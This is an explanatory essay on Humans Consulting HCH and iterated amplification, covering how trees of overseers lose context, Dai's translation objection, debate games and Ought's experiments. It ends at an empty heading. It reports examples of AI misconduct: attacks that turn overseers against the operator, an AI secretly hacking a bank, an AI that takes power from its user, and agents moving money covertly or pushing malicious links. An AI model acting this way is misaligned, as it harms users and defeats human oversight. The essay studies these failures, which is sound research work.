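# How Trees of Time-Limited Human Overseers Can Fail from Within

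## How a tree of time-limited human overseers works

Humans Consulting HCH (HCH) is a thought experiment from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people want. A person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, and each copy can consult further copies. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed it as a definition of good judgment that could guide the training of AI on questions too large for one person to answer or even check. Other researchers have since argued that such a tree of people could produce dangerous answers even if everyone in it is honest.

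In *Humans Consulting HCH*, first posted in January 2016, Christiano (2018) imagines a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine too. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano called this his best way to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment", and added that it had plenty of problems.

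A *node* is one copy of the person, with one question and a fixed time to answer it. A *subquestion* is a question that a node sends to a new copy below it. Nodes share no memory, so each learns only from its question, any attached material, and the replies from the nodes directly below it. A node's clock stops while it waits for a reply, so the answer seems to arrive at once.

With a finite number of levels, the definition is simple. Let H₀ be the person answering alone, and let Hₙ be the person answering with the right to send subquestions to Hₙ₋₁. HCH is what this sequence approaches as n grows, though the sequence may not settle. If Hugh forwards every question unchanged, for example, the chain of copies goes on forever and nobody does any work. Vaniver, a commenter on Christiano's post, described a strategy that avoids this: answer the question directly if you can, and otherwise split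 it into smaller ones. Another commenter, cousin_it, pointed out that an endless tree might also be consistent with a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same answer. Christiano agreed that the definition then allows several solutions, and that someone would have to rule out a bad one. In a tree with a bottom level, this particular ambiguity disappears because the lowest copies answer without help.

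### One question on three levels

Suppose Hugh's old car needs a £1,400 repair. He wants to know whether to pay for it or scrap the car and buy a used one for £6,000. He has fifteen minutes and a folder with twelve years of repair records. He attaches the folder to a subquestion without opening it.

| Node | What it sees | What it asks | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | "Repair my car for £1,400, or scrap it and buy one for £6,000? I drive 8,000 miles a year." | Questions A and B | "Repair it. That saves about £400 a year." |
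| A | "What will this car cost per year for three years at 8,000 miles a year, including a £1,400 repair?" The records are attached. | Questions A1 and A2 | "About £2,700 a year." |
| A1 | "Going by these records, which other parts will probably fail within three years, and what would they cost?" | Nothing | "The clutch, about £700." |
| A2 | "What do fuel, insurance and tax cost per year for this model at 8,000 miles?" | Nothing | "About £2,000." |
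| B | "What would a £6,000 used car cost per year for three years at 8,000 miles a year?" | Questions B1 and B2 | "About £3,100 a year." |
| B1 | "How much value does a £6,000 used car lose in three years?" | Nothing | "About £2,400." |
| B2 | "What do fuel, insurance, tax and routine repairs cost per year for such a car at 8,000 miles?" | Nothing | "About £2,300." |

Node A spreads £1,400 and £700 over three years and adds £2,000. Node B spreads the £2,400 in the same way and adds £2,300. All seven copies are Hugh, but they know different things. B does not know there is an old car. A1 has read the records but does not know that anyone is considering scrapping the car. The top copy knows about the possible scrapping but never reads the records.

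A tree's size grows quickly with each level. Ought's *Factored Cognition*, a project page from a non-profit that studied how to split up reasoning, asks the reader to imagine fifteen minutes of work with 100 fast copies of oneself, each of whom has 100 more. Those two levels of helpers bring the tree to 10,101 nodes and about 2,500 hours of thought. In a comment on Christiano's post, cousin_it asked what a tree could do with ten levels, ten subquestions per node and a day for each person, which comes to about 1.1 billion person-days, or three million years. Christiano guessed that this was roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if messages could contain pointers to other material, and said that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it was also unsure, since nobody can become fluent in calculus in one day.

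### From the tree to a trained model

Nobody can run a tree of that size with real people. *Iterated amplification* is a training scheme meant to approximate one. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), a person H splits a question into subquestions, gets answers to these from copies of a model X, and combines them into a final answer. X then learns to produce that final answer directly. At first X's answers are noise, so H works alone and X learns the simple answers. H then uses those to build slightly better answers, which X learns in turn, and the cycle repeats. The ideal end point is HCH, a model that gives the same answers as a person who can consult it.

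So whether this is safe depends on two questions, whether HCH is safe and, if it is, whether the trained model approximates HCH in a way that is also safe. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) treats the first as a matter of *outer alignment*, whether the training target is a good one. The second falls largely under *inner alignment*, whether training yields a model that really pursues the target. A commenter on a post about Christiano's approach called the two problems "target" and "hitting the target", and gave evolution as an example of missing, since its target was genetic fitness but it produced human beings, who care about other things.

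The second question is also hard. Hubinger notes that training reaches HCH only with infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. Christiano and colleagues expect the model to find its own way to the answers instead of following the tree, perhaps with shortcuts that treat a problem as a whole, so its internal reasoning may not resemble a conversation between copies of Hugh. They tested the training on five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and used a hand-written program instead of a person to split up the problems. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. This is decent evidence that the training loop can work, but the three researchers say their results don't show whether people can split up interesting real tasks.

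Failures within the tree belong to the first question, and better training can't remove them, because if HCH gives dangerous answers, a more faithful imitation of HCH will give them too.

### Why each person gets so little time

*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Saunders, 2018) puts the time for one node at between fifteen minutes and a day. The time is short mostly because of how the system is trained. A machine-learning system needs many examples to imitate, and the only concrete way Ought knew to get examples of deliberation was to record people taking explicit steps in narrow contexts. Someone who thinks about a problem for a year supplies one example, and most of the reasoning stays in that person's head. Someone with fifteen minutes has little time to build up private understanding, so whatever the next person needs has to go into a message.

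Short time limits also make people delegate. A progress update from Ought (2018) describes experimental software in which every workspace had a time budget. A user could spend that time on the question or give part of it to a subquestion. Ought also limited how much a workspace could contain, again to get people to break their work into small units.

How much a node may read is a separate choice from how long it may work. Saunders calls a node a *high-bandwidth overseer* if it may read as much of its input as its time allows. A *low-bandwidth overseer* may read only inputs from a small fixed set and passes everything else on unread.

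### Corrigibility and internal failure

Corrigibility is the property Christiano most wanted the tree to have. *Corrigibility* (Christiano, 2017) explains the term by listing things an AI system should help its user do, including finding out whether they built the right system, correcting its mistakes, staying informed about its behaviour and keeping effective control of it. An agent is *corrigible* if it cooperates with the person it serves, stays honest and open to correction, and does not work around them.

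This differs from having good goals. Christiano gave the example of an AI that optimizes an accurate definition of his long-term values. It would probably take power away from him in the short run, to expand faster and make him safer. He would call such a system aligned but not corrigible. *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020) quotes this example. It also includes a comment Christiano made on its draft, saying that iterated amplification aims to avoid *intentional* catastrophic actions but does not guarantee that catastrophic mistakes will be avoided. This distinction matters for any objection to HCH, because a tree that gives Hugh poor advice about his car is incompetent, which is a weaker charge than saying that the tree works against him.

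An *internal failure* is a failure of the tree that remains even when every copy is perfect and every person in it means well. Such failures come from how the work is divided and from what the nodes pass to each other. Three kinds recur.

*Lost context* is information or know-how that the answer needs but no single node has, because the task was split. Suppose a mechanic wrote in Hugh's records that rust had weakened the frame. Node A1 is looking for parts and prices, and the frame is not a part anyone would replace, so A1 may never pass the remark up. The top copy then recommends the repair without knowing about the rust. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Zhu, 2018) gives an example in which the tree pursues the wrong goal. An operator wants to raise YouTube's revenue. One group of helpers proposes raising the number of views, and another group, which was never told about the revenue goal, succeeds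 in raising the number by counting every view three times.

An *adversarial subquestion* contains an attack, a message that makes the node reading it stop cooperating. The attack may be there by design or by chance. Zhu mentions a "weirdly compelling argument" that leads well-meaning agents to behave unpredictably or to work against the operator. The person at the node was trustworthy before reading the message, and an exact copy of that person will react the same way.

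*Dangerous computations spread over the tree* can happen without such a message. Each node carries out a step that looks harmless on its own, but together the steps form a process that none of the people would have agreed to run. A billion copies following simple instructions can do whatever a large computer program can do, including search for something harmful, possibly without any single node being corrupted.

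### Why proponents expected the tree to be safe

The designers of HCH choose someone they trust, and that person sits at every node. The tree consists entirely of humans, and the designers can control what those humans do. Hubinger describes the hope that all the optimization should therefore come from the humans, rather than from *memetic selection*, in which ideas prevail in the tree because they are good at spreading. By optimization he means whatever pushes the answers towards some goal. He grants that people in the tree might still carry out a misaligned policy, by accident or on purpose.

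Human judgment also enters at every step, including the steps where values matter. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a city choosing between two designs for a transit system. They divide the question into usefulness, cost and risks, and then divide cost into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. The person handling construction might look up comparable projects and ask how this one differs. In HCH, a person decides each time how much delay is worth how much money and which risks are acceptable. A conventional training method might instead reward a measurable stand-in such as passenger satisfaction, and a system that pushes hard on a stand-in can learn to manipulate the passengers.

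If the nodes write to each other in ordinary language, an outsider can also open any branch, read the question and judge whether the answer makes sense. The internal states of a neural network are harder to check. How reassuring this is depends on whether the human's job is to use common sense, follow a manual or stand in for a table of prepared answers.

Christiano relied on something like a proof by induction to get from single nodes and messages to a whole tree, which has billions of them. A person working alone is corrigible. If that person's helpers are corrigible, then the person working with the helpers should be corrigible as well, and the same step can be repeated for each added level. But small distortions may pile up on the way down, and Zhu accepts that the helper a hundred layers below would by default have an extremely distorted picture of what the operator cares about. The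 proposed remedy is for a corrigible helper to ask for clarification when it is unsure what the person above wants, instead of acting on a guess.

Christiano went further and argued that corrigibility repairs itself. An agent that understands its user's wishes only roughly can still tell that the user would want it to understand them better and does not want to be deceived. It will therefore help to correct its own errors and will build successors that are easier to correct. He compared this to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a misstep leads back to the path, rather than along a balance beam. A later critique, *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, disputes this, arguing that on an older conception of corrigibility, nothing pulls a system back towards corrigibility itself, and engineers only get the chance to keep improving the system's other properties.

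Internal failures most directly threaten the ravine argument, which is the most ambitious part of the case. It assumes that errors are small and that whoever could correct them hears about them. The second assumption fails when a copy has lost the relevant context and doesn't know there is anything to ask about, or has read a successful attack and no longer wants to ask. Christiano granted that learned corrigibility does not adequately protect against failures of robustness. In the original HCH post, he also described a tension between safety and ability, since the system can do less when the human is more guarded. Zhu's FAQ, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, lists as an open problem how to make a group of aligned agents more capable without introducing misaligned behaviour.

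## Translating a sentence no one may read whole

In the example of Hugh's car, the mechanic had written down the remark about rust, so a more careful copy could have passed it up the tree. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI alignment, proposed a harder case of lost context. A bilingual person can translate a sentence well without being able to explain how. If a tree cuts the sentence into fragments and sends them to different copies of that person, every word reaches someone, but no copy can use the skill of translating whole sentences.

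Dai (2018), in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, compared such a skill to the connection weights in a large neural network. Nobody can read the knowledge off the weights, and it shows only when the network receives the kind of input it learned from. For a translator, that input is a sentence and its surroundings. The translator therefore can't write the skill into a message for the next copy. Christiano wanted to split even short inputs for security, because a few words leave little room for an attack.

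### What each reader returns

Cohn-Gordon and Goodman (2019) give two English sentences, "I cut my finger" and "I cut my finger off". The word "off" changes the meaning of "cut", even though "my finger" separates the two words. Suppose a tree has to translate the longer sentence into French and gives each fragment to a different bilingual copy.

| Fragment | What its reader returns | What the whole sentence needs |
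|---|---|---|
| "I cut" | "Je coupe" or "J'ai coupé" | "Je me suis sectionné", a past tense of a verb for severing, in the form French uses for things people do to themselves |
| "my finger" | "mon doigt" | "le doigt", because French says "the finger" here |
| "off" | "éteint", as of a lamp | No word of its own, since the verb now carries the meaning |

The combined replies read something like "I cut my switched-off finger", although no reader has made a mistake. One commenter on Dai's post observed that a person who sees a single word understands it and can think of sentences in which it would be ambiguous. But that person can't find out whether any of those sentences is the one the tree was given.

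The textbook chapter *Machine Translation* describes a translation as a complex function of the entire input, and notes that the words of two languages need not match in number or order. But reading the entire input doesn't guarantee a correct translation. In 2019, Google Translate and the research system Fairseq received both sentences about the finger in full and translated them into the same French sentence, which doesn't specify whether the finger is still attached.

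A sensible tree would work out what the text means and then express that meaning in the other language, rather than translate word by word. Christiano sketched this approach in the comments on Dai's post. Nodes would ask what a phrase could mean, whether it is an idiom, how its grammar combines the parts, and where similar constructions occur in a database. For "cut off", asking whether it is an idiom would probably be enough.

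Dai asked to see this done on a sentence with a subtler ambiguity, about "some of the undisciplined children in his class", who couldn't sit still for more than a few seconds. It could mean that only some of the undisciplined children were restless, or that the undisciplined ones were restless in general. Christiano's top copy tries every way of cutting the sentence in two, asks for the plausible meanings of both halves, and then asks which meanings fit together. Each half goes through the same procedure. The sentence has twenty words, so there are 19 places to cut it, and if no copy reuses another's answer, the tree contains 3¹⁹ questions about phrases, or about 1.2 billion. Christiano wrote out only one cut, which led to the first reading. He thought the tree would have to go much deeper to reach the second, and he wasn't sure it could without a very large database search or a deliberate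 search through nearby meanings.

Dai used translation as an analogy for the main concern, corrigibility. When Dai introspected on being helpful, it seemed to involve forming a picture of the user, interpreting the request in light of it, and then weighing the request against the user's values and the need to keep the user in control. Much of this depends on knowledge and judgment that people can't put into words. An overseer without them would be too literal and would misread requests without realising it, just as people with a shallow grasp of a language often don't notice that a sentence is ambiguous. This is a problem for the hope that a helper will ask for clarification when unsure, because a helper that misses the ambiguity wouldn't be unsure.

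### Fifteen minutes with a textbook

The tree can lose know-how even when nobody restricts what a copy may read. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Saunders asks whether a person who doesn't understand the material in a mathematics textbook could solve one of its problems in fifteen minutes by delegating to others who don't understand it either and who each get fifteen minutes with the book.

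Suppose the problem is to prove that a compact subset of a Hausdorff space is closed. The top copy doesn't know what "compact" means and asks. The reply uses the term "open covers", so another copy looks that up. After a few rounds, the top copy has a correct definition in plain words but still doesn't know how to use it. A student who had done thirty exercises would recognise the kind of proof that works here, but the tree has to try many approaches and check each one. This might succeed with enough copies, and Ought later ran experiments with real people to see how far such splitting gets.

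Alex Zhu's *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019) considers an extreme case of this worry. An overseer has *universality* if it knows at least as much as any computation it has to judge. Zhu asked whether HCH could have this property when it judges an AI that proves theorems in the style of Srinivasa Ramanujan, the Indian mathematician famous for flashes of insight. In one story, Ramanujan heard a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The house numbers to the left of house x add up to the same total as those to its right. Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction that solved the puzzle for streets of any length, and said he had known the form of the answer the minute he heard the problem.

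The numbers on the left add up to x(x − 1)/2 and those on the right to n(n + 1)/2 − x(x + 1)/2. Setting these equal gives x² = n(n + 1)/2, or (2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1. With u = 2n + 1 and v = 2x, this becomes u² − 2v² = 1, a case of Pell's equation. Its solutions come from cutting off the continued fraction for √2 at certain points, which gives u/v = 3/2, 17/12, 99/70, 577/408 and so on. The fraction 577/408 gives n = 288 and x = 204, the only answer in the range.

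A tree could check every line of that. Zhu agreed that spelling out reasoning in words is enough to verify Ramanujan's results, but saw no reason it should reproduce the intuitions that led to them. A commenter on Zhu's post replied that the legend is exaggerated, since an experienced mathematician could spot Pell's equation within a minute and its link to continued fractions is standard. The mathematician Bruce Berndt, who proved all 3,542 theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks, is convinced that Ramanujan worked out every step.

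The commenter attributes such quick recognition to hundreds or thousands of hours spent on one area of mathematics. That makes Ramanujan less mysterious, but it doesn't help the tree much, because no copy of Hugh can catch up in fifteen minutes. The copies benefit only if Hugh put in those hours beforehand.

The tree may also need far more computation than Christiano assumed. He had assumed that HCH, with a budget of kN for some constant k, could learn everything known by a computation that it could simulate with budget N. Another commenter guessed that the tree would have to analyze the theorem prover to find out why it works, and that the computation required could grow faster than any polynomial in N. A weaker version of the scheme would flag every computation that the tree can't understand within its budget. That is safer, but it might flag an AI with Ramanujan's gifts.

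### Progress, preservation and drift

In the theory of programming languages, a type system is safe if it has progress and preservation, and a tree needs two properties that can be given the same names. *Progress* means that a person can either answer a question directly or split it into easier ones. *Preservation* means that the answer assembled from the subanswers is as good as an answer to the original question. Cutting "I cut my finger off" into three fragments gives progress without preservation, and handing the whole sentence to the next copy does the reverse.

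Suppose "easier" means "needs less computation". For a single split to make progress, no subquestion can be harder than the original, and at least one must be easier. Finding the split and combining the replies must each take less computation than answering the question outright. Even then, several small operations can together take more computation than the large one they replace. Questions can also keep getting easier without ever becoming easy enough for a person to answer.

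Perfect preservation requires the two answers to mean exactly the same thing. A looser version lets them differ by up to ε, measured for instance by how much worse off someone would be for acting on the tree's answer. But shifts in meaning can add up across steps, so the total can exceed ε even when each shift is below it. If there are n steps, the total is only guaranteed to be below nε.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 0 stands for the same meaning, 1 stands for an unrelated one, and ε is 0.05. If every split and every combination shifts the meaning by 0.02, each step passes the test, but three steps in the same direction add up to 0.06. A tree with ten levels of splitting takes ten steps down and ten back up, so the total shift can reach 0.40. If the shifts go up or down the scale at random, they partly cancel, but the typical total is still about 0.02 × √20, or 0.09. To keep the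 total within 0.05 for certain over twenty steps, each step would have to stay within 0.0025.

A manual that tells all copies how to read common questions could make the individual shifts smaller, but it would not help with a mistake in the manual itself. Dai asked what would happen if the whole field of linguistics were wrong about some concept. Every copy would then make the same error, and running several versions of the question would not expose it.

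Dai also doubted that a tree could find out where a bad translation went wrong. When a neural network makes a mistake in training, an algorithm works out how each weight contributed and adjusts it. A programmer debugging translation software can check whether an intermediate result sounds right, but that takes intuition that the tree has lost. Saunders suggested working backwards from the corrected answer and asking at each node which change to a subanswer would have helped. Christiano expected instead to add the failure to a store of experience and rely on whatever mechanism makes decisions from that store.

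### Splitting the task anyway

Christiano accepted that breaking tasks down would make the tree lose abilities, as in the translation example, but wrote, "I propose to go on breaking tasks down anyway." Nobody would see the whole French sentence, so the translation would get worse. After enough rounds, the tree might be unable to translate French at all and could only recommend a dictionary. He called the person at each node of such a tree an "impoverished overseer", who can respond only to the billion most common queries.

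He thought this could still be acceptable. To him, the important question was whether enough impoverished overseers could together become arbitrarily capable, even if they could not solve some problems that one ordinary person can. They could make up for missing knowledge by learning to use resources outside the tree, including human experts. A trained model could then keep what it learned in a form as rich as anything it might have learned directly.

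HCH was supposed to extend one trusted person's judgment, but much of that judgment is know-how that is lost when the task is split. Saunders concluded that when overseers read only small inputs, people work out explicitly how to reason, and the AI learns that explicit version instead of learning to reason from humans.

Dai went further and asked why the scheme would still need a person. As far as Dai could see, such a tree could match the best translation software only if the overseer acted as a "human transistor", carrying out small steps of a neural network's calculation and ignoring what the words mean. Engineers could run that calculation on a computer instead. Saunders answered that preparing a person to suggest meanings for a word takes less effort than compiling a dictionary. Dai replied that dictionaries already exist. Christiano named two advantages of the tree. A person can do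 more with a small input than hand-written code can, and, more importantly, iterated amplification might turn a correct but hopelessly slow algorithm into a competitive one.

For that to work, a model has to learn all the subtasks, which may be harder than the task itself. Dai pointed out in 2018 that machines could learn to translate but not to do the linguistics in Christiano's plan. That gap has largely closed, since language models can now discuss grammar and idioms as well as translate. Dai's other example remains more convincing. A model might learn to predict one property of a molecule from measurements, while a tree that reached the prediction by reasoning would have to simulate the molecule's quantum mechanics. Christiano replied that the tree could skip the physics and look for whatever pattern the ordinary model uses. But if nobody can explain why the pattern works, someone has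 to argue separately that it is safe to rely on.

### From a cat to a single pixel

Christiano had some evidence that a tree of small steps can recover an ability that seems to require seeing the whole. He had played three rounds of a game in which two debaters try to convince a judge about the contents of an image. One debater claims that it shows a cat because it has pointy ears, and defends this with a simpler claim, such as that two lines meeting at 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background. The claims get smaller until the debaters disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may then look at. Christiano believed that the honest debater wins quite easily. A tree could follow the same steps in reverse, from pixels up to "cat", and he took this as strong evidence that amplification can classify images.

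The game also works fairly well on the sentence about the finger. One debater says the finger came off, because "off" belongs with "cut". The judge can check that the last word is "off" and that a dictionary lists "sever" as a meaning of "cut off", so nobody has to understand the whole sentence.

It works less well where no dictionary entry can settle the matter. A pixel has the same brightness whatever surrounds it, but a sentence three pages earlier can change what a word means. If the debaters disagree about whether "What a genius" is sarcastic, agreeing on every letter doesn't resolve their dispute. The honest debater can point to earlier passages, but the judge needs a feeling for tone to see why they matter. The image game also relies on the judge's abilities. One person who tried a version with cats and dogs reported that the debaters conveyed most of their information by drawing boxes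 around ears and eyes, which meant something only because the judge was good at recognising images.

The debaters also have an advantage over the tree because they have seen the picture. OpenAI tested a similar game in which two debaters take turns revealing pixels to a judge who is otherwise blind. Its researchers explained that they gave the debaters *knowledge* the judge lacks as a substitute for *capabilities* the judge lacks, and that each pixel stood in for a point in a discussion. A later version, *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, shows the judge 4 of an image's 36 cells, again chosen by much stronger agents. Dai's objection is about a missing capability, so these experiments bear on it only indirectly.

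Without debaters, the tree must also find the argument. In an image of a million pixels, two debaters can reach a single pixel in about twenty steps by repeatedly halving the disputed area. This works because one of them already knows the image shows a cat and can tell where the other is wrong. A tree in which nobody has seen the cat may have to explore a huge number of branches. The game is therefore better evidence that a tree could check a proposed translation than that it could produce one.

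### Learning the missing skill from outside

The remaining option is to consult outside experts. A tree that knows no French can ask a professional translator, and a tree that doesn't know what being helpful involves can study books and recordings or question people. Dai answered that this only moves the problem. If the tree shows the outside expert large pieces of material, it may corrupt the expert and then learn from a corrupted source. If it shows only small pieces, the expert's know-how stays as inaccessible as Hugh's. Christiano had admitted as much when he made the proposal, writing that using outside information involves weighing benefits against risks, and that his scheme had not removed this problem, only potentially isolated it from the agent's training.

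The two also disagreed about what kind of failure this was. Dai imagined a user asking an AI to make some money, and the AI secretly hacking into a bank because it doesn't know the user would object. Christiano considered this incompetence, which a competent system would probably avoid. In his view, the AI would be incorrigible only if it hid the hack *because* it expected the user to correct it. Dai later acknowledged misreading what Christiano meant by corrigibility and added a note to the post. Christiano called the post a reasonable but not decisive objection to his best guess about how amplification could work.

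On Christiano's narrower definition, Dai's argument shows that the tree still has much to learn, not that it would turn against its user. Christiano agreed that a small core of reasoning could not reliably detect ambiguities, but he hoped for a core that stays corrigible as the tree grows and gets better at understanding its user. Dai suspected that such an AI, at roughly human level, would either make many more mistakes than a human assistant or have to refuse most requests. Christiano thought it need not be more dangerous than a human assistant, because understanding the user is only one of many things that make an assistant safe.

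## People solving problems in short turns

Between September and November 2018, Ought ran a relay with 103 volunteer programmers to see whether people could solve hard problems in short turns. Each player worked on a mathematical programming puzzle for ten minutes and then passed it to someone who hadn't seen it before. The players started 40 puzzles and solved four.

The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website that checks answers automatically. One is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The first player received only the puzzle, and each later player also received a shared document with notes and the code written so far.

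Some puzzles split easily into parts. Suppose you want to count the ways to write n as a sum of positive whole numbers no larger than k. Each sum either leaves out k or uses it at least once, so the number of ways is p(n, k) = p(n, k − 1) + p(n − k, k). A player who spots this can ask the next player to program the formula, and the next player doesn't need to know what it is for. With n = 100 and k = 99, the answer is 190,569,291.

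One participant recalled making the most progress on jobs of this kind. On a puzzle about primes, earlier players had worked out that they needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, and ten minutes was enough to write one. On other puzzles the same participant opened a ten-page document with no clear next step, and a few times spent the whole turn reading. Players began to mark their notes with brackets and strikethroughs to show what later players could skip, and some used their turns just to tidy up.

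The longest chain had 41 players, who together spent almost seven hours on one puzzle. One wrong line of code remained in the program to the end and probably contributed to their failure. Finding a bug often requires understanding both the puzzle and the program, which is hard to do in ten minutes. On another puzzle, 13 attempts produced an answer that was wrong by one hundred-millionth.

The organisers estimated that one player would have needed 20 to 90 minutes to solve each puzzle alone. The relay players spent a total of 48 hours, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle, which means many puzzles probably got about as much time as one person would have needed. But nobody ran a proper comparison with people working alone. The players were also inexperienced and spread thinly, and only 25 puzzles had chains of more than five people. Ben Goldhaber, who led the project, later said the result wasn't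 particularly informative because the puzzles, the teams or the software could have been at fault.

Before anyone played, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah predicted that a relay would need more than 250 hours, or 1,500 turns, to solve a proposed puzzle that might have taken a single programmer five hours. For easier puzzles, Shah thought that perhaps the fifth player would ignore the notes and work out the answer. Another participant said, in an account made public second-hand, that the notes were mostly useless and that eventually one person, usually the same one, solved the whole puzzle in a single turn.

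### Judging one step of an argument

Checking an argument in pieces should be easier than finding a solution in pieces. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) tested this kind of checking with 51 Roger Ebert film reviews. An employee read a whole review and made a claim about it that was either very probably true or very probably false. The employee then supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against the subclaims.

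Each judge saw one step of this argument and estimated how likely its conclusion was to be true. Some judges had to assume the subclaims were true and assess the main claim. Others saw a subclaim and the quotations for and against it. A step contained at most about 600 characters of evidence, while a whole review might have 5,000. The write-up reports 2,722 judgments, with at least four people judging each step, but doesn't give the number of judges or a time limit.

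A claim passed only if every step in its argument passed. Ought analysed 49 of the arguments, 25 of them for false claims, so rejecting every claim would have been right 51 per cent of the time. Judges who saw a claim with no evidence did no better than chance. Accuracy rose to 65 per cent with quotations alone and 69 per cent with both subclaims and quotations. With both, 11 claims passed and 10 of them were true, but 14 true claims failed.

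These figures overstate accuracy, because the researchers chose the rule for passing a step after seeing the data. For the arguments with subclaims, the best rule was roughly to reject a claim if any judge put any step below 23 per cent. Under a more ordinary rule, where about three quarters of the judges had to put each step above 50 per cent, accuracy fell to 59 per cent. The choice of rule mattered a great deal because judges disagreed so much about the same step.

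Some of the mistakes clearly came from lost context. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which could easily describe teenagers. But the reviewer meant immature adults, and elsewhere mentioned that one was a college graduate. In general, a quotation q can make a false claim S look likely, with P(S | q) above 0.6, even though P(S | q, t) is below 0.1 given the whole text t. The second expert had only 200 characters for a rebuttal, and often no passage that short could undo the first impression.

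Judges also missed gaps in arguments. In one case the subclaims established that a film made political statements and that the reviewer was glad it was spreading despite a ban in China. The main claim was that the reviewer was glad the *political statement* was spreading, but the reviewer cared about the film's artistic take on history. The second expert could not point out the gap, because rebuttals had to be quotations and there was no way to show by quoting that something was missing. Under one rule, nine false claims passed, and in eight of them judges had overlooked missing evidence.

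The experiment tests less of HCH than the relay does, because people who had read the entire review did all the splitting. Like the game about the cat, it tests whether people can check an argument that someone else has found. It failed to show that a second level of argument helped, although some judges at that level had more text to read. Ought hoped that arguments five levels deep would eventually work on whole collections of books.

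### When a model chooses the subtasks

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI language model, divided each question into about nine subtasks, answered them and rated its confidence in each answer. It sent the 59 participants the subtasks where its confidence was below 0.8, about a fifth of the total. The participants could see the original question, but the model assembled the final answer.

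The researchers used questions on which the model's uncertainty was unusually high. The table shows the number of correct answers, using the majority vote when several people answered the same question.

| Questions | Total | People alone | Model alone | Split into subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of facts to look up (FACTS Search) | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 |
| Long stories (QuALITY) | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
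| Very hard specialist questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Logic and other puzzles (BIG-Bench) | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Whether an AI assistant is behaving suspiciously (three datasets) | 17 | 9 | 14 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 46 | 36 |

Xu and colleagues report that splitting gave 29.5 per cent correct answers overall, compared with 35.2 per cent for people alone and 37.7 per cent for the model alone. The whole deficit came from the questions about suspicious behaviour. On the other 105 questions, splitting gave 36 correct answers and people alone gave 34, a difference too small to mean much.

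Splitting worked best on questions that chain facts together, such as finding a politician who took up a post in the year when two other things happened. Each fact needs a separate search, and people did nearly half of these searches. The gain on long stories is weak evidence about human delegation, because the model did almost all the subtasks itself and scored the same without splitting.

The 17 failures on suspicious behaviour happened because GPT-5-mini wrote subtasks about the topic of the conversation and none about whether the assistant was acting suspiciously. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link while they talked about gardening, and the model produced ten subtasks about weeds, groundcover and keeping cats away. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and the model produced 14 subtasks about spreadsheet columns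 and checking payments. It answered them all confidently and passed none to a person. Random guessing would have got about half of the original yes-or-no questions right, so the final answers had apparently stopped addressing them.

Much stronger models now exist, and Xu and colleagues suggest an easy improvement: instructing the model to check whether the assistant's behaviour fits its stated goal. A person at the top of HCH might well think of that without being told. But the failure required neither a hard question nor a dishonest helper. The subtasks were sensible questions about gardening, and someone who received only one would have had no reason to object.

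None of the three experiments closely resembles HCH. The relay was a chain of different people with no training in dividing problems. The film arguments had two levels, and the 2026 study had one round of splitting by a model with a fixed prompt. Nobody tested a deep tree, exact copies of one person, or people and models trained to split questions well. The experiments do count against the idea that ordinary people can easily solve problems this way on their first attempt.

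### The infinite bureaucracy

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who had worked at several start-ups, thought the relay's result was easy to predict. In 2022 he published a deliberately one-sided attack on splitting up problems as an approach to alignment, in which he called HCH "The Infinite Bureaucracy". In his view, anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen people knows that humans are bad at dividing intellectual work.

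The usual defence is that copies of Hugh, unlike office workers, all want to help. Wentworth replied that most office workers want to help too. He had worked at start-ups of about 20 people where hardly anyone schemed for credit, and they still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Some bureaucracies, such as intelligence agencies, exist to inform a decision-maker at the top, much as HCH does, and as far as he knew they were no less dysfunctional than the rest.

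He thinks the real shortage is of good places to divide a problem. A division is good when the people on one side need to know little about the other, and people rarely find new divisions like that. An engineer who agreed with him described teams of ten who constantly had to explain things to each other. Sometimes the best solution to a problem with a laser was a different algorithm, so someone had to understand both. The engineer expected such a project to collapse if 100 people each spent a tenth of the time on it.

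Instructions are another weak point. Wentworth compared managers to legislators, who can't write a law that settles every strange case and so leave many decisions to judges. Managers don't have time to decide everything, so employees have to use their own judgment. In the example of Hugh's car, when the top copy asks what a £6,000 used car would cost per year, node B has to decide whether to count the days Hugh would spend looking for one. If node A counts the days his old car would spend at the garage and B leaves out the search, neither node can see that the comparison is unfair.

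More helpers don't necessarily solve this. Someone who can't tell an expert from an impressive fraud probably can't tell who would be good at spotting frauds either. Wentworth gave the example of a business owner and a lawyer who write a contract together. The owner knows what the contract is for and the lawyer knows the law, but Wentworth would expect a better contract from an owner who also knew the law. People have had centuries to find a general solution to this problem, and could have made a lot of money from one, but they still haven't found it.

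### How copies differ from colleagues

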